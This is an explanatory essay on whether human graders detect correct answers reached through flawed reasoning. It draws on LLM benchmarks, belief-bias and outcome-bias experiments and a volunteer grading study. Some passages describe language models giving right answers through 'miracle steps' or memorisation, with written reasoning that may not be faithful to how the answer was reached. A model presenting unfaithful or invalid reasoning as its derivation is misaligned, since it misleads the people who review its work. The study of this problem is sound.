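# Can human graders catch right answers reached through wrong reasoning?

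## What counts as a right answer with wrong reasoning, and how detection is measured

A reader can check two parts of a worked solution separately. The final answer may be a number, a choice among options, the statement of a theorem or the output of a program. The reasoning trace is the written steps that lead to it. Usually both are right or both are wrong, but wrong reasoning can still lead to a right answer. Suppose six notebooks cost £7 each and the buyer has a voucher for £8 off. A pupil writes 6 × 7 = 44, then 44 − 8 = 34, and answers £34. Both lines are false, since 6 × 7 is 42 and 44 − 8 is 36, but the answer is right because the second error removes the £2 that the first one added.

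A flawed-but-correct solution reaches the right final answer even though at least one step is false, missing or does not follow. Researchers often call it a false positive because it passes a test of the answer. Teachers have always seen such solutions, but they have become a research subject because large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, now write long solutions to problems in mathematics, science and programming, and people have to decide which to trust. Measuring how often human reviewers notice the flaw requires defining what counts as a flaw and what counts as noticing it.

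### Four combinations of answer and reasoning

| | Sound reasoning | Flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | Both checks accept | The answer check accepts, the argument check rejects |
| **Wrong answer** | Almost never happens | Both checks reject |

Only a right answer reached through flawed reasoning can show whether a reviewer read every line of a solution or just glanced at the last one. Either reviewer could reject a wrong answer with bad reasoning and accept a right answer with good reasoning.

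The bottom-left cell, sound reasoning with a wrong answer, is nearly empty, because if every step follows and the last step states the answer, the answer is right. *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Amjad, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that comes close, a word problem about planting flowers in which the steps correctly arrive at 5 but the final line reads 6. That reasoning is sound only if the final line is left out. In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 3,400 machine-written mathematics solutions with errors marked by experts. They found such cases less than 1% of the time and excluded them. A few may be due to errors in the answer key. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that expert auditors found incorrect reference solutions among the flaws in the physics tests they examined.

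Two ways of supervising a model treat the top row differently. Outcome supervision trains or checks a model by its final answers only. In the simplest version, a solution scores 1 if its answer matches the reference answer (the trusted correct one) and 0 otherwise, so the pupil's £34 gets full marks. Process supervision trains or checks a model by the quality of its individual steps, so it depends on how well a person or program can identify the faulty ones.

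### How a wrong argument reaches a right answer

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked four annotators to review 680 solutions that a small language model had written to 170 mathematics problems, and to sort those with right answers but flawed reasoning by type of error. Several of their cases resemble the notebook sum. In one, the solver calculates a probability of 9/20 when the true value is 7/22, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, which is 29 for both fractions.

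A guess is more likely to be right when there are few options. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) mapped which steps of a model's solution feed into which later ones, to trace errors to the answers they supported. On AIME, an American school competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, 55 of Qwen2.5-32B's errors fed into a final answer, and only 3 of those answers were right. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, 102 of 267 were. Lee and colleagues attribute the gap to GPQA's short list of options, which seems the most likely reason, although the tests also differ in subject.

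A model may also have the answer in memory already. Mang and colleagues use "miracle steps" to describe solutions that go through invalid working and then give the correct result without deriving it. In one of their examples, the model solves a wrong equation, gets x = −827, and gives the correct answer, x = 73, on the next line. To see where such answers come from, they made the model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. The right answer was among them for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. The figure was 83% for problems where the model had produced a miracle step, and 63% for problems where its solution had other kinds of flaw. Sixty-four random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer about 6% of the time, so luck does not explain this. Memorised answers might, though Mang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation.

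Finally, a false step may have no effect because nothing later depends on it. For example, a solver might find x = −5 when x is 5, but the question asks for the absolute value. Or the solver might finish a correct derivation, then add a check and get one coordinate of it wrong. Missing that error is much less serious than missing the leap to x = 73. Definitions differ on how to treat these harmless errors. Mang and colleagues told their automatic grader to ignore any error that the solution later corrects and to count the rest.

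### Invalid arguments and unfaithful ones

The memory cases also raise the question of whether a written argument is faithful, which is easy to confuse with whether it is valid. An argument is invalid if some step does not follow, and unfaithful if it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. It can have either fault without the other. A model that has memorised the solution to a famous problem can write out a correct textbook derivation that played no part in producing its answer. The pupil with the notebooks accurately wrote down the reasoning used in the sum, but that reasoning was wrong.

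Someone who has only the text can judge only its validity, so a human grader who "detects wrong reasoning" has detected an invalid text. Judging faithfulness requires access to the model, as in the test with 64 candidates. Lee and colleagues tried another approach on two open models. They hid an earlier step from the model, measured how much the probabilities of the words in a later step shifted, and compared these causal influences with the logical links in the text. The influence scores predicted the links no better than a crude rule that ties each step to its nearest neighbours. This does not prove that the written reasoning misrepresents the model, because distance between steps may itself blur the measurements. But it does mean that the logical links in the text and the causal influences in the model can't be inferred from each other.

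### Measuring detection

The detection rate is the share of flawed solutions that a reviewer marks as flawed. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound solutions that the reviewer marks as flawed. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who marks every solution as flawed has a perfect detection rate, and one who marks none has a false-alarm rate of zero.

Overall accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, folds the two together and can hide the flawed-but-correct case completely. The counts in *ProcessBench* make this easy to work out. One of its four parts has 1,000 solutions to problems from MATH, a widely used set of competition questions:

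- 500 have a wrong answer and flawed reasoning
- 406 have a right answer and sound reasoning
- 94 have a right answer and flawed reasoning

A grader who only compares the last line with the answer key would get 906 of the 1,000 verdicts right, an accuracy of 90.6%, with no false alarms. This grader would detect 500 of the 594 flawed solutions, or 84%, but none of the 94 with right answers. On the school-level part of the collection, the same grader would score 98%. The relevant measure is therefore the detection rate among solutions with right answers, which can't be calculated from pooled results alone.

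Real checkers can fail in much the same way. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports tests of process reward models, programs that score each step of a solution. On the hardest part of *ProcessBench*, one of them passed 95.0% of the sound solutions and found the error in 4.0% of the flawed ones. A plain average of those numbers is nearly 50%, which makes a nearly useless checker look mediocre. Zheng and colleagues therefore use the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), which stays low whenever either number is low. Here it is 7.7%. On flawed solutions with right answers, nine of the eleven programs found the faulty step less than half the time on average.

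In those tests, finding the error means localisation, or naming the step where the reasoning first goes wrong. The first error is the natural target because it is debatable whether the steps after it count as wrong. If a solver miscalculates x as 2 when it should be 3, the next five lines may be correct algebra using the wrong number. Localisation is a stricter test than detection because it exposes graders who call a solution flawed for a bad reason. It is also harder to agree on. Annotators in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) agreed at a rate of 0.859 on whether a physics solution contained an error, but at a rate of 0.434 on which step it was.

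All these rates depend on knowing which solutions are flawed, which is usually decided by a panel of experts. The common safeguard is double grading, in which two reviewers judge the same solution independently. Zheng and colleagues instead gave each solution to three people with doctoral-level mathematics and added as many as two more until three agreed. The annotators were given reference solutions because they were hesitant and slow without them. Even so, the team discarded about 30% of the solutions for lack of agreement. The remaining solutions are presumably the clearer cases, so a detection rate measured on them probably overstates reviewers' ability a little.

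### How common the case is

Solutions with right answers but flawed reasoning are rare on easy problems, so missing them there matters little, but they are much more common on hard ones. Among the right answers in *ProcessBench*, which came from open models of 2024, experts found faulty reasoning behind 3.5% on school arithmetic, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the two parts with Olympiad-level problems.

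*Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. On 146 competition problems, the models gave the right answer 80.1% of the time, but mathematics graduate students accepted the reasoning in only 39.7% of the solutions. Of the 117 right answers, 49.6% had sound reasoning. For International Mathematical Olympiad problems, the figure was 0 of 13. The standard was strict. One step that did not follow failed the whole solution, so a small gap in the reasoning counted the same as a blind guess. The Open Proof Corpus, a collection of AI solutions graded by Olympiad contestants, shows a similar gap between right answers and valid proofs.

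Mang and colleagues checked one solution per question by hand for leading models of 2025. Flawed-but-correct solutions made up 4 of 29 for GPT-5-thinking, 8 of 27 for Gemini-2.5-Pro, 11 of 26 for Claude-4-Sonnet-thinking and 12 of 25 for o4-mini. A fair sample of competition problems would give lower rates, because these 32 questions were easy to get right for the wrong reasons. The small baseline model had answered each one correctly at least once in 32 attempts, but never with sound reasoning. The o4-mini figure should be discounted further, because its solutions were so terse that the annotators sometimes struggled to tell whether the model had missed a step or just not written it down.

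The most recent survey, *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026), tested eleven models on hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems. It attributed between 8.2% and 44.1% of right answers, depending on the model, to shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search, with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%. This category is wider than invalid reasoning. In one example, a model has to find six consecutive primes with a given 32-digit product. It takes the sixth root, tries primes near it, and stops when the product matches. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the match proves the answer is right, and a referee would have trouble naming a false step.

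A panel of AI judges did the counting, and its results also show why both error rates matter. The panel agreed with human experts on 75.4% of a test sample, but it missed 40 of the 103 shortcuts that the experts had confirmed and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 clean solutions. Ren and colleagues' conclusion that their percentages are lower bounds follows only if shortcuts are common. If those two error rates are fixed, false alarms outnumber misses when the true share of shortcuts is below about 30%, and most of the reported figures are in that range. The false-alarm rate evidently varies, since the panel flagged just 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, but the numbers still don't establish a lower bound.

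Long traces complicate this, because reasoning models, which write out extended working before they answer, make many false starts. Lee and colleagues tracked whether the errors in such traces fed into the final answer. Averaged over three models and two tests, 79.6% of erroneous steps did not, while 14.4% fed into a wrong answer and 6.0% into a right one. Of 30 unused errors they inspected by hand, 12 belonged to a strategy the model had dropped, and the model had caught and corrected another 10. An AI judge did the original labelling, and a manual check found that about one in five of the "errors" it labelled were not errors. Even so, the share of unused errors is large enough to matter to a human reviewer, because it makes a false line in a long trace weak evidence that the answer lacks support. The reviewer has to find out whether the answer depends on that line, which can take much longer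 than spotting it.

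## Invalid arguments with believable conclusions: the reasoning experiments

Psychologists studied bad arguments for true conclusions decades before language models began writing them. They mostly used syllogisms, in which two premises and a conclusion relate three categories. Logic alone determines whether a syllogism is valid, so experimenters don't need experts to label it, and they can choose separately whether its conclusion is believable. People tend to accept arguments with believable conclusions whether or not the arguments are valid, which is known as belief bias.

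### Police dogs and guide dogs

Suppose no highly trained dogs are vicious, and some police dogs are vicious. Does it follow that some highly trained dogs are not police dogs?

The conclusion does not follow from the premises. It is tempting to accept because nothing in the premises contradicts it and it is obviously true, since guide dogs are highly trained. But in a country where every highly trained dog worked for the police, who also kept a few vicious, untrained dogs, both premises would hold and the conclusion would be false. The premises do prove that some police dogs are not highly trained, since the vicious ones can't be, but most people find that conclusion much harder to believe.

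Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave problems like this one to 24 undergraduates at Plymouth Polytechnic, none of whom had done such a task before. Swapping the two kinds of dog in the premises makes the believable conclusion valid and the unbelievable one invalid, so the same words yield four types of problem, valid or invalid, with a believable or an unbelievable conclusion. Each student solved one problem of each type, each on a different subject, with the premises in a passage of about 80 words that read like a news article. The students had instructions to treat the passage as true, to answer yes only if the conclusion necessarily followed, and to take their time.

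Two further experiments followed, with 64 and 32 students. These are the percentages of conclusions that the students accepted:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Valid, believable** | 92 | 86 | 91 |
| **Valid, unbelievable** | 46 | 62 | 53 |
| **Invalid, believable** | 92 | 66 | 67 |
| **Invalid, unbelievable** | 8 | 13 | 6 |

The arguments in the third row are the experimental equivalent of a solution that reaches the right answer through wrong reasoning. Students detected 8%, 34% and 33% of them in the three experiments, compared with 92%, 87% and 94% of invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. In the first experiment, 22 of the 24 students accepted the invalid argument and 22 accepted the valid one, so their verdicts on believable conclusions gave no indication of whether an argument was valid. That result is probably too extreme, because the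 sample was small and each student saw only one problem of each type. A better estimate is that students detect about a third of the invalid arguments and reject 9% to 14% of the valid ones.

The later experiments also ruled out some simpler explanations. In the second experiment, one group saw only the premises, without the passage, and another did not have to give explanations. Neither group did noticeably better or worse than the rest. In the third, the instructions said to answer yes "if, and only if" the conclusion followed, and repeated this at the end. Participants still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

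Some students thought aloud as they worked, so Evans and colleagues could see where they started. On invalid problems with believable conclusions, 46% of the recordings mentioned only the conclusion, and students accepted the argument in 73% of these cases. In another 24%, they went from the conclusion back to a premise, and accepted the argument 78% of the time. In 27%, they went from the premises to the conclusion, as a careful reader of a proof would, but still wrongly accepted the argument 54% of the time. Starting from the premises went with better judgement, though the students chose their own order, so the better reasoners may have preferred it.

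### Why people accept them

One explanation, called selective scrutiny, is that people accept a conclusion they agree with and check the argument only if they dislike the conclusion. If so, students should have gone back to the premises much more often when the conclusion was unbelievable. They did so only a little more often, as the share of recordings that mentioned only the conclusion fell from 43% for believable conclusions to 38% for unbelievable ones. Evans and colleagues considered this shift too small to account for the difference in verdicts.

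Mental-model theory instead assumes that everyone starts to check but some stop early. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) describes it among several rival accounts. The reader forms a picture in which the premises and the conclusion both hold, perhaps with the trained dogs in one group and the vicious police dogs in another. If the conclusion is believable, the reader stops there. If it is unbelievable, the reader looks for a different picture in which the premises hold but the conclusion fails, such as the country whose police own all the trained dogs.

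A related explanation is that people misunderstand what "necessarily follows" means. When they notice that the premises neither prove nor contradict the conclusion, they fall back on what they already believe. In *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, Newstead, Pollard and colleagues (1992) treated this misunderstanding and selective scrutiny as the two main explanations for why logic affects people's verdicts more when the conclusion is unbelievable than when it is believable.

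All these accounts imply that people are worse at telling valid from invalid arguments when the conclusion is believable. A simpler possibility is that they are just as good at it but say "valid" more readily. They would then accept more arguments of both kinds, valid and invalid.

### Sensitivity or response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists also use to study perception and memory, separates these two possibilities. It assumes that each argument gives the reader some impression of strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but the two ranges overlap. The reader says "valid" whenever the impression exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is the distance between the two averages, and response bias is the position of the threshold. In the simplest version, both ranges follow normal curves of equal width, and sensitivity is

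d′ = z(share of valid arguments accepted) − z(share of invalid arguments accepted)

where z converts a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve.

Comparing raw percentages can mislead because the curves are not straight lines. Suppose a reader has a d′ of 1. With the threshold halfway between the two averages, this reader accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the threshold drops by one standard deviation, the figures become 93% and 69%, a gap of 24 points. The smaller gap makes the reader seem worse at logic, but d′ is still 1 and the reader has only become more lenient.

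Dube, Rotello and Heit argued in 2010 that three decades of research had made this mistake. They asked people to rate their confidence in each verdict, which shows how the acceptance rates would change at several thresholds. The rates for valid and invalid arguments formed a curve when plotted against each other, as signal detection theory predicts, and believable and unbelievable conclusions lay on the same curve. Rotello and Heit (2014), in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, give the acceptance rates from one of these experiments. People accepted 86% of valid arguments and 61% of invalid ones when the conclusions were believable, and 68% and 32% when they were unbelievable. The formula gives similar sensitivities of 0.80 and 0.94, although the gaps of 25 and 36 points look quite different. The threshold moves by about 0.7 standard deviations.

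Dube and colleagues also shifted the threshold without using beliefs. They gave two groups the same abstract syllogisms, half of them valid, but told one group that 85% were valid and the other that 15% were. Based on the figures Rotello and Heit report, the first group accepted about 30 percentage points more of the syllogisms. A reviewer who expects most of a model's solutions to be sound may become lenient in the same way.

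Klauer and Kellen soon reanalysed the data and argued that the curve is really a straight line when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", and that belief bias is more than a response bias. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2013), in *The SDT model of belief bias*, used the same kind of analysis as Dube's team and found that believability did affect accuracy, but only on complex syllogisms.

Another way to remove the threshold is to show people two syllogisms and ask which one is valid, since a general readiness to say "valid" doesn't help them choose. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* reports no belief bias when people could see both syllogisms at once. When they could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately, which a shift in threshold cannot explain. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response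 bias*, used a two-step version of the model and concluded that belief bias is a shift in threshold.

The largest analysis supports the threshold explanation overall. Trippas, Kellen and colleagues combined 22 studies with 993 participants and found that believability had no general effect on people's ability to tell valid from invalid arguments, although it seemed to affect some people's. They also found that the simple version of the model fitted the data, which earlier researchers had doubted. They included only studies with confidence ratings, which excluded the 1983 experiments. The formula gives sensitivities of 0.7 for believable and 1.4 for unbelievable conclusions in the second experiment in the table above, and 0.9 and 1.6 in the third. Averaging over many people can distort such figures, but a change of threshold alone would probably not produce gaps that large.

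Under either explanation, reviewers miss more invalid reasoning when the conclusion is believable. In the data that Dube and colleagues interpreted as pure response bias, people still rejected only 39% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, compared with 68% of those with unbelievable ones. The remedies differ, however. If reviewers have become lenient, they could be stricter, though they would then reject sound solutions more often, or they could compare solutions side by side. If they have stopped checking the reasoning, they need a reason to keep checking it.

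### Time pressure and ability

Time pressure makes belief bias worse. Evans and Curtis-Holmes (2005) gave some participants only ten seconds to respond to each syllogism. These participants relied more on belief and gave fewer logically correct answers than those without the limit. This fits dual-process theory, in which quick judgement based on belief competes with slower reasoning based on logic. On this account, a deadline cuts off the slower process.

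Later work complicates the idea that belief is fast and logic is slow. According to *When fast logic meets slow belief* (2016), people may have information about an argument's validity early on, which makes it harder to explain why they ignore it. The paper offers no simple answer, but one possibility it suggests is that some people mostly follow logic while others mostly follow belief. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* proposes that both processes run in parallel and that people need time to resolve conflicts between them. Consistent with this, the 157 participants in the first experiment of *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) were slower and less accurate when validity and believability conflicted.

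More time does not eliminate these errors, however. The students in 1983 had no deadline and still accepted two-thirds or more of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions. According to Rotello and Heit's summary, Trippas, Handley and Verde found that believability affected accuracy when people with higher cognitive ability had unlimited time to judge complex syllogisms.

People who can't find a counterexample to a complex syllogism will do badly whatever its conclusion, but those who can will do well if they look for one, and an unbelievable conclusion gives them a reason to look. This may be why abler people show the effect more strongly: their ability improves their performance mainly when they are already suspicious. If the same applies to expert graders, their success at finding errors behind wrong answers would overstate their success at finding errors behind right ones. But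 this is a guess, because general cognitive ability is not the same as training in mathematics or medicine.

### Judging a decision by its result

People also judge decisions by their results when they have all the information the decision-maker had. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to operate. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. The decision, and therefore the quality of the thinking behind it, is the same in both versions.

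Twenty undergraduates rated decisions like this from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They gave the physician an average of 0.85 after success and −0.05 after failure. Across all seven matched pairs of cases, a good outcome raised the average rating by 0.70. Each student saw both versions of each case, spaced apart. Many said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, so the design probably understated the effect.

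People judging a medical case might suspect that the physician knew more than they were told, so Baron and Hershey tried gambles on a fair roulette wheel. When someone turned down a certain $200 for an 80% chance of $300, people rated the decision 7.5 after a win and −6.5 after a loss, on a scale from −30 to 30. The gamble's result affected ratings even when the person took the $200 instead. People rated that choice 15.1 if the gamble would have paid nothing and 9.3 if it would have paid $300.

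People let outcomes affect their ratings even when they thought they shouldn't. Baron and Hershey asked eight participants in the medical experiment whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said no, but all seven still gave higher ratings after good outcomes. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the outcome, but all four had favoured successes.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw one version. Average ratings were 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. Only 44 people said the outcome should not count, and they too rated the decision higher after success (1.71 against 0.96). Most of the others thought the outcome should count, so for them the effect is partly a disagreement with Baron and Hershey about what makes a good decision. Neither study included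 a version with no outcome, so it is unclear whether success raises ratings or failure lowers them. In grading, the first would mean being too lenient on flawed solutions with right answers, and the second would mean being too harsh on partly sound solutions with wrong ones.

### Rejecting one's own argument

Agreeing with a conclusion seems to affect how people judge the argument for it, even when they wrote that argument themselves. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2015), Trouche, Johansson and colleagues recruited 237 people online to solve five syllogism-like problems. Participants chose one of five answers to each problem and justified their choice. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their answers.

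On one problem, the experimenters told each participant that they had given a different answer, and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's. About half of the participants noticed. Among those who did not, 56% rejected their own argument. The rejection rate was 66% when the argument was for a wrong answer and 41% when it was for a right one.

A second experiment, with 174 people, added an earlier stage in which participants gave a quick, intuitive answer before writing an argument for it. Writing the argument rarely changed their minds, and they were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. Those who didn't notice the switch rejected 69% of their own arguments for wrong answers and 43% of those for right ones. Trouche and colleagues call this selective laziness: people are uncritical of their own arguments but can criticise the same arguments when they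 think someone else made them.

But the switch changed two things at once, because participants thought both that someone else had written the argument and that they had given a different answer. Trouche and colleagues point out that an author always agrees with the argument's conclusion, like a reader of a syllogism with a believable conclusion. A grader who has worked out the answer independently and sees it at the end of a solution also agrees with the conclusion, despite having written none of the solution.

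These percentages are a limited measure of how well people detect flaws, for two reasons. People who had originally answered correctly were more likely to notice the switch, so the remaining sample contained a larger share of people who had been wrong. The experimenters also sorted the arguments by answer, without grading the reasoning, so some of the rejected arguments for right answers may have been bad and sensible to reject.

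### A believable conclusion is not a known answer

The students in Plymouth already had beliefs about dogs and cigarettes. A grader usually has no prior opinion on whether the answer to a competition problem is 29 or 31, and comes to believe an answer by solving the problem, reading a reference answer or trusting the solution. A grader with a reference answer is also more certain of the conclusion than people are of a merely plausible statement. That certainty could make the flaw harder to see, but it could also make the answer easier to set aside, because the grader only has to decide whether the reasoning is sound.

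Relying on the conclusion was also always a mistake in the syllogism experiments, because only half the believable conclusions were valid. With real solutions, a right answer is evidence of sound reasoning, so a hurried grader who trusts the answer will rarely be wrong on school arithmetic but often will be on Olympiad problems. Baron and Hershey similarly allow that a decision's result is fair evidence about the decision-maker's thinking when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. A grader who has the full solution has less need for such indirect evidence.

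The flaws also differ. The police-dog argument has no false line, but its conclusion doesn't follow. To see this, a reader has to imagine a case that the text never mentions. When a pupil writes 6 × 7 = 44, anyone can catch the error without looking at the final answer. The syllogism experiments therefore bear most directly on gaps and unjustified leaps. Tests on worked solutions, such as the 2026 experiment in which 195 volunteers graded school mathematics, are needed to show whether a right answer also keeps graders from noticing plain mistakes.

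## 195 volunteers grading school mathematics

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, asked 195 people to grade worked solutions to school mathematics problems, some of which reached the right answer through faulty reasoning. The graders marked down 74.5% of these, and 80.3% of the solutions where both the reasoning and the answer were wrong. They did much better than the students, who caught about a third of the invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions.

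The difference of about six points suggests that a right answer makes flaws only slightly harder to catch. But it is hard to interpret because the solutions with right answers had different flaws from the ones with wrong answers. Most of the difference may come from skipped steps, which many teachers would forgive.

### Four ways to break a solution and keep its answer

Sun and colleagues started with problems that had correct worked solutions. They damaged either the solution or the question in one of four ways but kept the final answer the same. They call the result the Valid-Answer-Invalid-Reasoning dataset, or VAIR.

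One problem from their instructions to graders is enough to show all four kinds of damage. A class has 24 students. Half are reading silently, a third are playing board games, and the rest are doing homework. How many are doing homework? A sound solution has four lines:

- 24 ÷ 2 = 12 students are reading
- 24 ÷ 3 = 8 students are playing board games
- 12 + 8 = 20 students are reading or playing
- 24 − 20 = 4 students are doing homework

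| Flaw | What the grader sees | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Missing premise** | The question is just "How many students are doing homework?" The four lines follow as before. | The question doesn't mention 24 students, a half or a third. |
| **Shuffled steps** | 24 − 20 = 4. 12 + 8 = 20. 24 ÷ 2 = 12. 24 ÷ 3 = 8. The answer is 4. | The first two lines use numbers that only later lines work out. |
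| **Missing step** | 24 ÷ 2 = 12. 24 ÷ 3 = 8. 24 − 20 = 4. The answer is 4. | Nothing explains the 20. |
| **Circular argument** | The students doing homework are those the other two groups leave over. Only 4 meets this condition, so the answer is 4. | The solution assumes the 4 that it should derive. |

The first two rows closely follow examples that the graders saw. The last two apply the researchers' methods to the same problem. Sun and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, write the circular arguments used in the study in confident, academic-sounding prose with as little arithmetic as possible.

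None of the four flaws is a miscalculation, so the experiment can't show whether a right answer keeps graders from noticing a plain mistake like 6 × 7 = 44. In the shuffled and shortened solutions, every line is true and the fault is in how the lines connect, much as in the argument about police dogs.

The missing premise is an odd case because 4 is the right answer only to the original question. The shortened question has no answer, and a grader who tries to solve it will discover this without reading the solution. With the other three flaws, a grader who solves the problem and compares answers will see no sign of an error.

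The full dataset has 1,001 flawed solutions, with 228 to 259 of each kind. About half the problems are school word problems, mostly from GSM8K, a widely used collection, and the rest are harder competition problems from MATH. The human graders saw only the school problems.

### How the volunteers worked

The participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. All were in the United States and had at least a secondary education, and their median age was 38. Each solved three problems and graded nine solutions. Three of the solutions were sound, three had flawed reasoning but a right answer, and three had flawed reasoning and a wrong answer.

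The 240 items came from 60 problems, each in four forms, one for each task. Sun and colleagues rotated the forms among the participants so that nobody saw the same problem twice, and so that harder problems in one condition could not explain the differences between conditions. Half the participants did the solving first and half did the grading first, which balanced out the effects of fatigue and practice.

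Participants earned $10, plus 10 cents for each item they got right. The median session took 37.8 minutes, or about three minutes per item including the instructions. Participants could use calculators but not AI, and the website blocked copying and pasting. They had to pass three check questions before starting. They were reasonably careful and had a small incentive to try hard, but they were not teachers and had no reference answer.

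They graded on a scale from 0 to 3. A 3 meant the solution was complete and correct, and a 2 meant it had minor errors. A 1 meant it was only partly right or had serious faults in its reasoning, such as logical leaps. A 0 meant that nothing in it was correct or that it made up facts missing from the question. Six graded examples followed, all about the class of 24. One, a shuffled solution, got a 1, and another, a solution to the shortened question, got a 0.

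Sun and colleagues then reduced the grades to two verdicts, counting a grade of 3 as accepting the solution and anything lower as detecting a flaw.

### What they caught

| Task | Correct responses |
|---|---|
| **Solving the problem** | 80.8% |
| **Grading a sound solution** | 83.1% |
| **Grading flawed reasoning with a wrong answer** | 80.3% |
| **Grading flawed reasoning with a right answer** | 74.5% |

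The volunteers did better than guessing because they accepted 83.1% of the sound solutions (second row), a false-alarm rate of 16.9%. A grader who picked grades at random would accept only 25%. The volunteers' 74.5% detection rate doesn't show this on its own, because three of the four grades count as detection, so the random grader would detect 75% of the flawed solutions.

Most of the volunteers must also have read the steps, not just compared answers. Suppose a grader solved 80.8% of the problems correctly, as the volunteers did, and rejected a solution only when its final answer differed from their own. Apart from solutions with a missing premise, this grader would reject about 19% of those with right answers, whether the reasoning was sound or flawed. The volunteers rejected 17% of the sound ones and 74.5% of the flawed ones.

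Some volunteers may still have started by solving the problem. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that people checking AI output may answer the question themselves when they know the answer. A volunteer who got a different answer would then have reason to mark down a sound solution, which could account for some of the false alarms. Errors in the source material explain very few of them, since *KisMATH* (2025) reports wrong answers or ambiguous wording in about 2% of 1,000 GSM8K problems, far below 16.9%.

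Sun and colleagues found that graders detected flawed solutions with right answers less often than flawed solutions with wrong answers (p < 0.05). The detection rate for flawed solutions with right answers was also lower than the accuracy on sound solutions (p < 0.001). This second difference is more statistically significant but less informative, because stricter grading alone could close it. The first comparison uses 585 responses per condition. The test treats them as independent, but each person gave three of them and about ten people graded each item, so the p-value is only approximate.

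Solving took the most time, grading flawed solutions took less, and grading sound solutions took the least. All of these differences were significant. People evidently slowed down when something was wrong, though perhaps only because shuffled steps are harder to follow. These times are averages for each condition, so they don't show whether the people who spent longer caught more flawed solutions. No graders were made to hurry or to take more time, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much extra time would help.

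Detection varied a lot by type of flaw. The volunteers caught roughly 50% of solutions with missing steps. They did better than chance, since they marked down only 17% of sound solutions.

### How much of the gap comes from the answer

If the four flaws were equally common among the 60 items, as they nearly are in the full dataset, the volunteers must have caught about 83% of the flaws other than missing steps to average 74.5% overall. That is slightly higher than the 80.3% they caught among solutions with wrong answers. On this estimate, missing steps account for the whole gap between 74.5% and 80.3%.

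Whether a missing step is an error depends partly on convention. In one VAIR problem, Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. The flawed solution calculates that he had 60 − 20 = 40 miles left after the first stop, and concludes that he travelled 25 miles between the stops. It leaves out 40 − 15 = 25. When Sun and colleagues gave this solution to DeepSeek-R1, the model flagged the omission as minor and awarded full marks. Many teachers would do the same, because any reader can fill in the subtraction.

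Researchers often take the stricter view. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) lists skipped steps among the flaws an AI judge should look for even when the final answer is correct. The rubric shown to the volunteers also mentioned logical leaps, but none of the six examples had one. Some volunteers who gave full marks to a solution with a missing step may have seen the gap and decided it did not matter. If so, the experiment counted a disagreement about standards as a failure to notice the gap.

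The opposite error is possible too. A volunteer who gave a 2 because the layout was untidy, or because of a mistake that was not there, got credit for detecting a flaw. Nobody had to say which step was wrong. The false-alarm rate allows a rough correction. If graders mark down 16.9% of all solutions for reasons unrelated to the real flaw, then the share of flaws they truly noticed is

(0.745 − 0.169) / (1 − 0.169) = 0.69

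or 69%. The same correction reduces the figure for wrong answers from 80% to 76%, and the figure for missing steps from about 50% to about 40%.

The wrong-answer solutions had different flaws. Gemini 3 Flash wrote them to look like real attempts, with any type of plausible error, such as an arithmetic slip, a wrong formula or a misread question. A wrong answer also gives graders another way to catch the flaw, because they can solve the problem themselves and see that the answers disagree. Their 80.3% on these solutions is almost the same as their success rate at solving the problems, as one would expect if many of them did this.

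The two sets therefore differ in at least two ways, and the type of flaw could have widened or narrowed the gap. Graders can easily spot a shuffled solution, especially if they have just seen an example, but they may miss a plausible misreading. The six-point gap understates the effect of the answer if the flaws behind the right answers were easier to see on the whole, and overstates it if missing steps account for the gap.

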